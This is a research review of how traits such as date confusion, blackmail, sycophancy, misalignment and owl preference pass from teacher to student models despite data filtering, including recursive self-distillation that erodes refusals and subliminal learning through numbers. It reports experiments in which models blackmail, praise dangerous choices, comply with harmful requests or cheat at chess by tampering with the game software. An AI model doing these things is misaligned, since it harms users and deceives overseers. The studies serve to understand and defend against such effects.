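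Students generally showed more of a trait when their teachers did, but not in a fixed proportion. They showed less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more often. In the loop model, a trait could grow from one generation to the next if students show more of it than their teachers. But this comparison doesn't measure hidden carry-over, because some of the blackmail may come from the students' own pretraining. The blackmail test is also a poor measure of how often a model would write something harmful in response to ordinary training prompts.

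### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Engels and Nanda next looked for the prompts that mattered most. They guessed several categories, such as prompts where an answer mentioned a date, included role-play or refused the request. For each, they tried both replacing the answers and deleting the prompts.

Date mentions turned out to matter for date confusion, and role-play for blackmail. The date category contained 734 of the 10,000 prompts and the role-play category 540. The results followed the same pattern for both traits:

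| Answers on the selected prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
| OLMo | Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini | Present |
| None, prompts deleted | OLMo | Absent |

The first two rows show that the teacher's answers to 5% to 7% of the prompts could determine whether the student had the trait. The third row shows that deleting those prompts did little to remove the trait if Gemini had written everything else.

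A likely reason is that deletion leaves the student with no examples involving dates, so it has to generalise from the remaining answers, which all come from a teacher with the trait. Engels and Nanda describe nearby behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap. A replacement answer shows the student how to respond when dates are involved. It also changes the model more than deletion does, because it trains the model towards a different answer, while deletion only removes the old one.

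In the loop model, deleting the date prompts removes most of the visible carry-over, and what remains of the trait is hidden carry-over. For date confusion and blackmail, hidden carry-over seems to account for nearly all of the effect, so a better harm filter would not have helped much.

Replacing the hazardous answers in *GR-SAP* had a similar advantage over deleting them. But changing only part of an answer may not be enough. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training data, and the retrained model used bold just as often. The rest of each answer was still in the original teacher's style, which may have been enough to bring out the habit. This was one informal test, and it needs repeating.

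Replacement is also difficult because the developer needs a second teacher without the trait, and that teacher may pass on unwanted traits of its own. Finding the right prompts is hard too. Few people would guess that role-play answers with no blackmail in them lead to blackmail, and almost every category that Engels and Nanda tried affected that trait. Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, in a category involving refusals, were enough to increase blackmail.

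### Why traits survive filtering

Engels and Nanda consider several explanations, and their experiments count against some of them.

Pretraining might fix a trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data could remove it. This can't fully explain date confusion or blackmail, since changing the teacher removed both. It may partly explain negative emotion, because Gemini 3 Flash still showed more of it than OLMo did when both had trained on the OLMo data.

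The prompts could also cause unwanted behaviour. A dataset full of trick questions might make a model behave oddly however good the answers are. Or the prompts may not cover a certain situation, leaving the model to rely on behaviour learned in pretraining. Either could explain why negative emotion changed with the prompts but not with the teacher. Date confusion and blackmail need another explanation, because they depended on which teacher model answered the same prompts.

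Another possible explanation is that filters miss very mild versions of a trait. For instance, an answer that is slightly cautious about a recent date might encourage open disbelief later. When Engels and Nanda gradually increased the share of Gemini answers in a random mixture, date confusion rose smoothly, as it would if many answers each contributed a little. Blackmail rose more quickly and less evenly. But this explanation fits some of the OLMo results poorly, because a coding solution seems unlikely to contain even a mild liberal lean.

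Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, is a less likely explanation. According to Anthropic's *Subliminal Learning* (2025), it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began training from different initial parameters, yet date confusion and blackmail passed from one to the other. Students' scores also did not consistently follow their teachers' scores, which is hard to reconcile with simple copying.

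This doesn't rule out every kind of hidden signal. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites earlier work in which a fine-tuned teacher's bias passed to students from other model families despite filtering. The cause is still unclear.

### The persona explanation

The explanation that fits the most results is that fine-tuning data influences the character a model adopts. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, each fine-tuning example is also evidence about what kind of assistant the model should be. Gemini's answers to harmless prompts might point to an assistant that also doubts the date, and deleting the prompts about dates would leave most of that evidence in place.

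A persona could likewise explain emergent misalignment. A careless or malicious character would give reckless financial advice and would probably misbehave elsewhere too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

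*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a "toxic persona" feature became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning examples were incorrect. The paper suggests using the feature to flag suspicious data. That would warn developers about effects on the model that a judge reading the examples one at a time might miss.

The OLMo results fit the persona explanation too. Coding problems alone were enough to bring out the assistant character, along with habits unrelated to code. Deleting the examples that displayed one habit had little effect because almost any remaining example could bring out the same character.

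But the three Gemini traits behaved differently, so a single "Gemini character" that the student either adopts or rejects can't explain them all. Researchers also can't use the idea to predict which traits belong to a persona. Refusal was easy to filter and validating feelings was not, although both seem typical of an assistant. Until researchers can make such predictions, the persona explanation is a plausible account of past results but is less useful for designing filters.

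In the loop model, hidden carry-over would then differ greatly between traits. A filter might control refusal well in every generation but have almost no effect on another trait in the same data, even if its error rates were the same for both.

### Other attempts on real data

Filtering has had some success with real preference data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a harmful behavior that arose by itself in OLMo 2 during DPO. They ranked the training pairs by their likely contribution to the behavior, then either deleted the top 30,000 or swapped their chosen and rejected answers. Ranking with a probe reduced harmful responses more than ranking with gradients or an LLM judge. Swapping the answers resembles replacement, because the model then trains towards the answer it previously trained against.

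The evidence for ordinary conversations is weaker. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model read a dataset and predict which kinds of misbehavior training on it would cause, then used the predictions to guide a filter. They tested the filter on 1,000 conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation check. On multiple-choice questions, it led to the least added misbehavior in three of the four models they trained and tied with an ordinary classifier for the least in the fourth. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of conversations at random.

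The advantage was also uncertain in longer conversations, where an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehavior. GPT-4.1's audit score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, but the margins of error overlapped. Training on a random half of the conversations raised it by 0.21. Losing data may therefore be harmful in itself, and a filter makes a model safer only if its benefit outweighs that harm.

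## Seven traits and one safe model followed through repeated training

The fine-tuning experiments on OLMo and Gemini each ended with a single student. If that student then taught another model, an unwanted trait could fade, hold steady or grow. Two studies from 2026 repeated such training for many rounds, with nearly opposite results. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) gave models an obvious trait and found that it rarely grew. (Repeating an idempotent operation changes nothing after the first time.) Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, 2026) started with models that mostly refused harmful requests and ended with models that complied with nearly all of them.

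### Seven traits passed on through text

Roe and colleagues chose seven traits:

- Bliss is a mystical, emotionally effusive tone.
- Lucky is superstitious optimism.
- Hopelessness is despair about the model's own ability to help.
- Sycophancy is extravagant praise for whatever the user proposes.
- Misanthropy is cynicism about human nature.
- Misalignment starts from examples of risky financial advice.
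- NVIDIA bear is pessimism about the chip maker's shares.

For each run, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that strongly displayed one trait. This model then wrote a dataset, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on it. That copy wrote the next dataset, and so on. Because each cycle restarted from the initial model, the trait could reach the next model only through the text. The researchers added no human-written data and did not filter what the models wrote.

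The experiments used three kinds of training. In SFT, the models answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they continued documents from an opening, such as a news headline, to imitate AI-written web text entering pretraining data. In DPO, the chosen answers came from the previous model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest model's answers.

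GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if:

max over cycles j ≥ 4 of (trait score in cycle j − trait score of the seeded model) ≥ 15

A trait counted as growing if its score exceeded the 15-point margin in at least one cycle. The margin keeps random variation between runs from counting as growth, but it can also miss a weak trait that grows quickly. For example, a score that rose from 5 to 19 over four cycles would not count as growth, even though it almost quadrupled.

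### Mostly fading or holding steady

Under SFT with restarts, most traits faded or held steady. Larger datasets helped a trait persist but did not make it grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 cycles.

Small changes in the amount of data could stop a trait from growing. The lucky trait grew in a small Qwen3 model when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. In a 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. In the document experiments, only 12 of 270 runs met the definition of amplification. Five of these involved bliss, five NVIDIA pessimism and two misalignment.

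Roe and colleagues also repeated SFT runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the same seeded model but made new random choices afterwards, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. When they retrained the seeded model too, it grew in only one of 170. The growth is probably less fragile than this suggests, because some retrained models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could move the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats, but the lucky trait grew again in none of 20.

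Traits grew most reliably with DPO, but only when each cycle continued from the previous model's parameters. Bliss and lucky rose strongly, misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment hardly rose at all. Continued training did not have this effect with the other two methods.

| Training method | Restart from the initial model | Continue from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Mostly faded or held steady | Similar to restarts, tested on hopelessness |
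| Synthetic documents | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No clear growth, tested on one model |
| DPO | Mostly no growth | Reliable growth for several traits |

DPO with restarts had one exception, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate. Even then, the trait score stopped rising after the second cycle.

In their online summary, also titled *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, the researchers call restarting the cleanest defence they have evidence for, but "likely unrealistic" because it would prevent developers from making cumulative improvements. They say they used extreme seed examples and purely model-written data because they had seen no growth in more realistic conditions.

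### Growth at the expense of coherence

When a trait grew under SFT or document training, the model's text usually became incoherent. One model reached nearly the maximum lucky score by writing little except emojis associated with luck. Models with growing hopelessness repeated apologies or single words, and a misaligned model wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because a developer would notice such a model and not release it.

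The safeguard is weaker under continued DPO. Coherence scores mostly stayed high while the trait grew, although the average sentence became much shorter. In most of these runs, the models' word choice became less predictable at first, so they were not just repeating one phrase.

Sycophancy is a more troubling exception because it grew under ordinary SFT in some runs without an obvious loss of fluency. The models praised users for maxing out their credit cards, stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Their answers followed a repetitive template, but a check for broken text alone could easily have passed them.

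### Training a safe model on its own answers

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but it is given extra information only when it acts as the teacher. Developers use this method to make a model behave as if it had received that information. In recursive self-distillation, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next update.

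Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied this method to two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They used 20 harmful prompts, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. One version of the procedure works as follows:

1. The researchers add a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent", to a harmful prompt.
2. The model writes an answer with the cue in view.
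3. At each token of that answer, the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token with the cue and without it.
4. They update the model so that its probabilities without the cue move closer to those with it.
5. They repeat the steps with the updated model and the next prompt.

The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = sum over tokens of KL(probabilities with the cue ‖ probabilities without the cue)

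KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This version is "off-policy" because the teacher writes the answer. In the "on-policy" version, the model writes the answer without the cue, and the researchers use the cue only to calculate the teacher's probabilities. The on-policy version also reverses the order of the two distributions in the formula.

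The researchers tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which were training prompts. The table shows how often the models complied after off-policy training with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Training prompts | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful prompts | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless prompts | 90% | 72% |
| Selected harmless prompts only | 70% | 83% |

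Another cue, "I like Owls", also raised Phi-4's compliance, to as much as 89%. On-policy training generally had a milder effect, with compliance between 47% and 57% for "Excellent". As a control, the researchers used the cue "Do not help with my request". Compliance then fell or stayed about the same, so self-distillation doesn't make a model unsafe with every cue.

The researchers then replaced the fixed cue with messages from simulated users, played by a smaller Qwen3 model. One user was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness, and both had instructions to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. But in the on-policy version, these users gave every answer positive feedback, so they praised the early refusals and would have praised unsafe answers later.

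In early trials, training on randomly generated harmless prompts did not make the models unsafe. The researchers therefore calculated how much an update on each harmless prompt would make the model favor compliant answers over safe ones. The compliant examples came from a model that had already become unsafe. They trained on the highest-scoring prompts and repeated the selection every 20 steps. An ordinary developer is unlikely to pick such prompts by accident.

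Choosing prompts with the lowest scores was not a dependable safeguard either. It slightly lowered Qwen3's compliance but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 55% in the off-policy version. For Phi-4 at least, training on harmless prompts may raise compliance even without much selection.

High compliance does not always mean very harmful answers. After training on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 complied with 83% of requests on SORRY-Bench, but its score on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful answers are, rose only from about 11% to 24%. These results describe a peak, because the researchers excluded models with too many nonsensical answers and then picked the training stage with the highest combined score on validation questions from the two tests. With longer training, these models eventually broke down as well.

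Before that point, they became unsafe while showing no loss of ability in mathematics or following instructions, so the coherence safeguard that Roe and colleagues describe would have come too late. The effect was stronger in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion).

### Why the two results differ

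Recursive self-distillation differs from Roe and colleagues' SFT loop mainly in that it continues from the updated parameters, trains on token probabilities as well as the written answer, and adds a cue in every round. None of these differences seems to be enough by itself.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained the original models on their 20 safe answers with ordinary SFT, and compliance fell slightly. They then kept the cue and the token-level matching but froze the teacher in its original state. Compliance did not rise, so the growth depended on a teacher that changed along with the student. Continuing to train the same parameters was not enough to cause the growth either, since it made little difference in Roe and colleagues' SFT and document experiments.

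A simple calculation, which comes from neither study, shows how the three differences could work together. Let D be how far a trait's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that an answer shows it) have moved from the initial model's. Let s be the share of the gap to its training target that a student closes in one round. The push is how far the cue moves that target beyond the teacher's own behavior. Then:

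- With restarts, next D = s × (D + push).
- With continued training, next D = D + s × push.
- With continued training and a frozen teacher, next D = D + s × (push − D).

Ordinary imitation adds no push, so with restarts the trait shrinks to s times its previous size each round. More training data brings s closer to 1, which makes the trait last longer. With continued training, the trait stays the same size. Both predictions fit most of Roe and colleagues' results.

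A steady push changes the outcome. In the following table, the trait starts in 0.1% of answers, s is 0.75, and the push doubles the odds.

| Round | Restart | Continue | Continue, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 0.49% | 1.3% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.71% | 15% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 0.79% | 97% | 0.20% |

The trait levels off with restarts or a frozen teacher, but the same small push accumulates over rounds when training continues and the teacher changes. DPO also creates a push because it rewards the difference between the newest model and the initial one. This would explain why traits grew under continued DPO and why the one rise under DPO with restarts soon stopped.

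The calculation can't explain the rare cases in which ordinary imitation made a trait grow, where the students must have overshot their teachers. The push in self-distillation also can't have been constant, because compliance stayed the same or fell when the researchers simply added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts. A developer who ran only that test would have had no warning of the effect of repeated training. The researchers suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens and that repeated training magnifies the change.

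Token-level matching may matter because it transfers probabilities that sampled text doesn't show. Suppose a teacher has a 1% chance of starting a compliant answer. Twenty sampled answers will all be refusals about 82% of the time, and a student trained on those answers learns only to refuse. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities also learns the 1% chance of complying. Neither study tried recursive self-distillation with restarts, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

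A reward can drive the growth of a trait in a commercial system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and examples of it appeared in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contained the habit, later training reused some of them, and the model became more likely to repeat the habit.

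### Biases the model already had

The seven traits were added artificially, so a restart always returned to a model that mostly lacked them. If the initial model already has a bias, restarting brings the bias back. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) draws on research into iterated learning, where each person in a chain learns from what the previous person produced. In theory, such a chain gradually settles on the learners' initial inclinations, whatever the first person was taught. An implanted trait should therefore fade, while a bias the initial model already had may grow.

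Experiments on existing biases support the second half of that prediction. In *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a classifier judged 46.8% of the news articles written by GPT-2, an early language model, to be right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on equal numbers of left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist articles by human writers. It rose to 67.6% after six rounds of training on the model's own articles, then stabilised.

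Wang and colleagues generated these articles deterministically, which removes the randomness from a model's choice of words and may have contributed. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows how always choosing the most likely answer can exaggerate a bias. If two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses, a model that picks the most likely label will label all of them nurses, while a model that samples labels at the rates it has learned keeps the share at two thirds.

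Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on how far a bias can grow when each round keeps the old data and adds new examples:

total growth in bias ≤ δ × (H + M) / H

δ is the largest amount by which a model's bias can exceed the bias in its training data. H is the number of new human-made examples per round, and M is the number of model-made ones. The limit is 2δ if half the new examples are human-made and 10δ if a tenth are. If none are, this formula gives no limit. The paper's tests on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text gave similar results. Toxicity grew over repeated training, but models that sampled their words were much more stable than models that searched for the most likely text.

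Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared restarts directly with continued training in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies it had written, then measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions. The table shows this gap for two ways of generating the biographies.

| | Start | Round 5, restarts | Round 5, continued |
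|---|---|---|---|
| Model completes the opening of a real biography | 13.2 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Model writes a new biography after seeing three examples | 13.2 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

The bias grew despite restarts. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that continued training made the growth stronger and steadier, but the gap followed that pattern only when the model completed real biographies. With the other method, the gap under continued training peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then shrank. By the fifth round, that model scored no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, so the gap probably shrank because the model was damaged, not because it had become fairer.

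### What a filter between rounds would have caught

Neither study of traits put a filter between rounds. A filter designed to detect one of Roe and colleagues' traits would probably have caught most examples, since the traits were easy to see. An ordinary harm filter would have caught fewer, because mystical language and pessimism about a company's shares are not harmful in the usual sense. Advice to put an entire bonus into one technology start-up might also pass a filter designed to find violence or weapons. Sycophantic answers may look harmless unless the filter also checks the user's proposal.

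Deleting examples would also have changed the amount of data, which in these experiments could turn growth into decay or the reverse. A fair test would therefore compare the filter with random deletion. Guo and colleagues made this comparison for language quality over ten generations with restarts. They kept either all the text, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated best at conveying information. Only the quality filter preserved the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning. This suggests that a filter's choices can matter over many rounds, beyond the effect of having less data, although the experiment did not test harm or filter errors.

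In recursive self-distillation, a filter that checked only the answers would have found little harmful text at first. Qwen3 originally refused 19 of the 20 harmful prompts, and its other answer was mostly warnings. Some of Phi-4's answers were more questionable. Asked how to hide evidence of a crime, it gave general advice about encrypted messages and hidden file data. A filter that also checked the prompts could have deleted all 20, but it would have had no reason to delete the selected harmless prompts.

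As the models became less safe, they would have started giving harmful answers to the harmful training prompts. A filter could have caught those answers, and deleting them might have slowed the decline in safety. But the remaining refusals could still have passed on some of the harmful tendency through the teacher's token probabilities, which do not appear in the text that a filter checks.

OpenAI did filter its training data for creature words, and the case shows how hard even a simple trait is to define. A search for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which were part of the same habit. Adding "frog" would have flagged mostly legitimate uses. OpenAI also removed the reward, so the effect of the filter alone is unknown.

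### What the results imply for the carry-over factor

Without a filter, the residue r equals the harmful share h, and the loop model becomes:

next h = b + (a + c) × h

These experiments can therefore estimate only the sum of visible carry-over, a, and hidden carry-over, c. For SFT and document training with restarts, Roe and colleagues' results suggest that a + c is usually about 1 or less. When a trait barely changed over 20 cycles, a + c must have been very close to 1, since a loss of just 5% per cycle would have left only 36% of it. Under continued DPO, a + c was above 1 until the trait approached its maximum.

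These translations are rough, because a trait score measures how strongly answers show a trait, whereas h counts harmful answers. Roe and colleagues also trained on data in which the trait was often widespread, and a model might react quite differently to the few harmful examples in a filtered dataset. In Rosser and Lee's test, a residue of 2.7% produced no visible misalignment, which suggests a low carry-over factor for that kind of harm. A high factor is also possible, since under the 15-point definition a rare trait could multiply several times before it counted as growth.

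Recursive self-distillation provides no estimate of a, because the first training answers were safe and the residue was close to zero. If hidden carry-over caused the whole rise in compliance, c depends on what counts as a generation. Phi-4's compliance rose 3.6-fold in four passes through the 20 prompts, an average c of about 1.4 per pass. Qwen3's rose 3.1-fold in six passes, or about 1.2 per pass. If each update counts as a generation, the averages are about 1.02 for Phi-4 and 1.01 for Qwen3.

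All four figures are above 1, the point at which no miss rate is low enough in the loop model. But they probably include some visible carry-over from later, harmful answers, and they apply to the training stage at which the models were least safe. They also depend on the cue, since compliance did not grow with "Do not help with my request". A developer therefore can't measure the carry-over factor once for a dataset and reuse it after changing the training method, the starting model or the cue.

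## A preference passed through ten generations of filtered numbers

To measure hidden carry-over on its own, researchers need training data in which the trait cannot appear, and lists of numbers come close. A model with a preference for owls can continue the sequence 192, 437, 362 without mentioning a bird, and a filter can delete every continuation that contains a letter. Yet a student model trained on the remaining numbers may start to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

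### From owls to misalignment

In the main experiment, the teacher has a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter discards anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. The student starts from the same base model, without the owl prompt, and learns to imitate the lists. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline after this training. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

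Misalignment passed through numbers too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned, then removed numbers with negative associations from their output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. The transfer may be incomplete. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned but did not reach their teachers' average rates of misalignment.

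More complex behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the software. They then trained students on the teacher's number sequences and token probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student saw no names or French in training, but answered in French for 23.5% of female names and no male ones.

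### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same parameters. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the core of the theorem for a single step. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ, and the student's parameters have not changed yet.

1. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how much each output changes when each parameter changes.
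2. The student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. This changes its parameters by η JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size.
3. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether it points the teacher's way:

Δᵀ(η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever the outputs reflect the teacher's change at all. The argument applies to prompts on any topic.

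An invented model has two parameters, x and y. Its preference for owls rises with x, and it outputs the number 3x + y. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's x by 0.1, so its number rises by 0.3. A student with the same starting values and a step size of 0.05 raises its x by 0.05 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.045 and its y by 0.015. It has copied half of the change in the number and almost half of the change in the preference. A shared starting point matters because a different model might output −3x + y. Copying the same rise of 0.3 would then lower x by 0.045 and slightly weaken the student's preference for owls.

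The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher has moved far. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that alignment lasted over many steps, but only on a small digit-recognition task.

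*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for language models. A system prompt about owls shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes the model favour owls and, as a side effect peculiar to that model, certain numbers. A student that imitates the numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the liking for owls. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on students. For four of the 16 animals tested on a Qwen model, the vector could not change the model's preferences, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

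### Three lineages of owl lovers

Each of these experiments ended after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations. They call such a chain of models a lineage.

The researchers began each lineage by fine-tuning a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 90 answers that all named the owl. This teacher, the only model in the lineage trained on text about owls, then wrote 30,000 continuations of random number sequences. A filter kept only those made up entirely of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on everything that passed. That student wrote the next 30,000 continuations, and the process repeated.

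At every generation, the researchers asked the model to choose an animal, using 20 differently worded questions three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. None of the original model's 300 answers mentioned owls.

| | Lineage A | Lineage B | Lineage C | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output that passed the filter | 65.7% | 96.5% | 86.7% | |
| Owl mentions, teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
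| Owl mentions, generation 1 | 53.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Owl mentions, generation 10 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Average share kept per step after generation 1 | 0.897 | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.898 |

The biggest loss came in the first step, the only one in which the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Over the next nine steps the pooled rate fell from 55.6% to 21.1%. If each step keeps the same share c of the trait, then:

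0.556 × c⁹ = 0.211, so c = (0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

In the loop model, this is a direct estimate of hidden carry-over. The filter blocks every owl word, so there is no visible carry-over, and fresh inflow is close to zero because the original model doesn't mention owls. At c = 0.90, the trait halves about every six or seven generations. It faded, as did the traits that Roe and colleagues followed through restarts.

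A constant rate describes the decline only roughly. The average share kept per step was 0.86 up to generation five and 0.93 after that, so the decline was slowing. Extending the constant rate to generation 20 gives about 7% owl mentions, while a curve that levels off fits the data slightly better and gives about 23%. Vo and colleagues say that ten generations of data are too few to distinguish a slow decline to zero from one that permanently levels off above zero.

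The estimate of 0.9 is also specific to these three lineages, and a randomly chosen teacher might give a different figure. The researchers specified lineage A in advance, but chose B and C because much of their teachers' output passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight mentioned owls in every test answer. The teacher with the lowest share left only 444 usable examples, and its lineage never picked up the preference.

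The small amount of data probably explains much of that failure. When Vo and colleagues cut lineage A's training data to 444 examples, owl mentions on an earlier set of questions fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the original model's 2.5%. So the format filter can weaken transfer by leaving too little data to learn from. But a developer who needs a fixed amount of data would have the teacher write more, which could undo this protection. Cloud and colleagues' format filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and they still trained every student on 10,000 examples.

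### A trait that behaviour does not show

Vo and colleagues also looked inside the models with a probe. For each lineage, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the internal activity of the other two lineages' teachers, and averaged these shifts into a direction v of length 1. They then measured how far each student had moved along it:

probe score = v · (student's activity − original model's activity)

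At generation ten, the score in one of the later layers was still about 57% of the teacher's, while owl mentions had fallen to 21%. The gap was wider when the researchers changed the system prompt.

| System prompt at generation 10 | Answers mentioning owls | Questions with a positive probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 38 of 180 | All |
| Empty | 0 of 180 | All |
| "You are ChatGPT, …" | 3 of 180 | All |

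A developer who tested these students only with an empty system prompt would have found no sign of the preference. To check for it, the researchers measured the difference in activity between each tenth-generation student and the original model, then added that difference to the original model's activity as it wrote. With the empty prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure with an untreated control lineage produced no mentions of owls.

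Building the probe requires the teachers, and a positive score doesn't identify the trait, so the probe is not a ready-made detector. Under the default prompt, even the lineage that never picked up the preference had a positive score, 15% to 18% as high as its teacher's. Vo and colleagues did not test whether a model whose answers no longer mention owls can still pass the preference on.

Results in these experiments often depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with a preference for wolves under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

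### Whether better filters help

A filter for lists of numbers can be crude, because it can simply check for letters. Ordinary text can carry a trait in more ways, though it also gives a judge more to examine. Gisler and colleagues tested how well a careful judge could filter such text. They had teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrase sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A judging model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or below or contained words related to the animal. A second judge rejected only about 2% of a sample of the accepted paraphrases.

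The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points compared with students of a neutral teacher, and the preference for eagles by 11.1. The preferences for wolves and elephants rose by two or three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. When a student was trained on faithful paraphrases by a teacher that preferred dolphins, its preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, even though the dataset contained no praise of dolphins for a filter to delete.

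Another possibility is to alter the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal. This does not work for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

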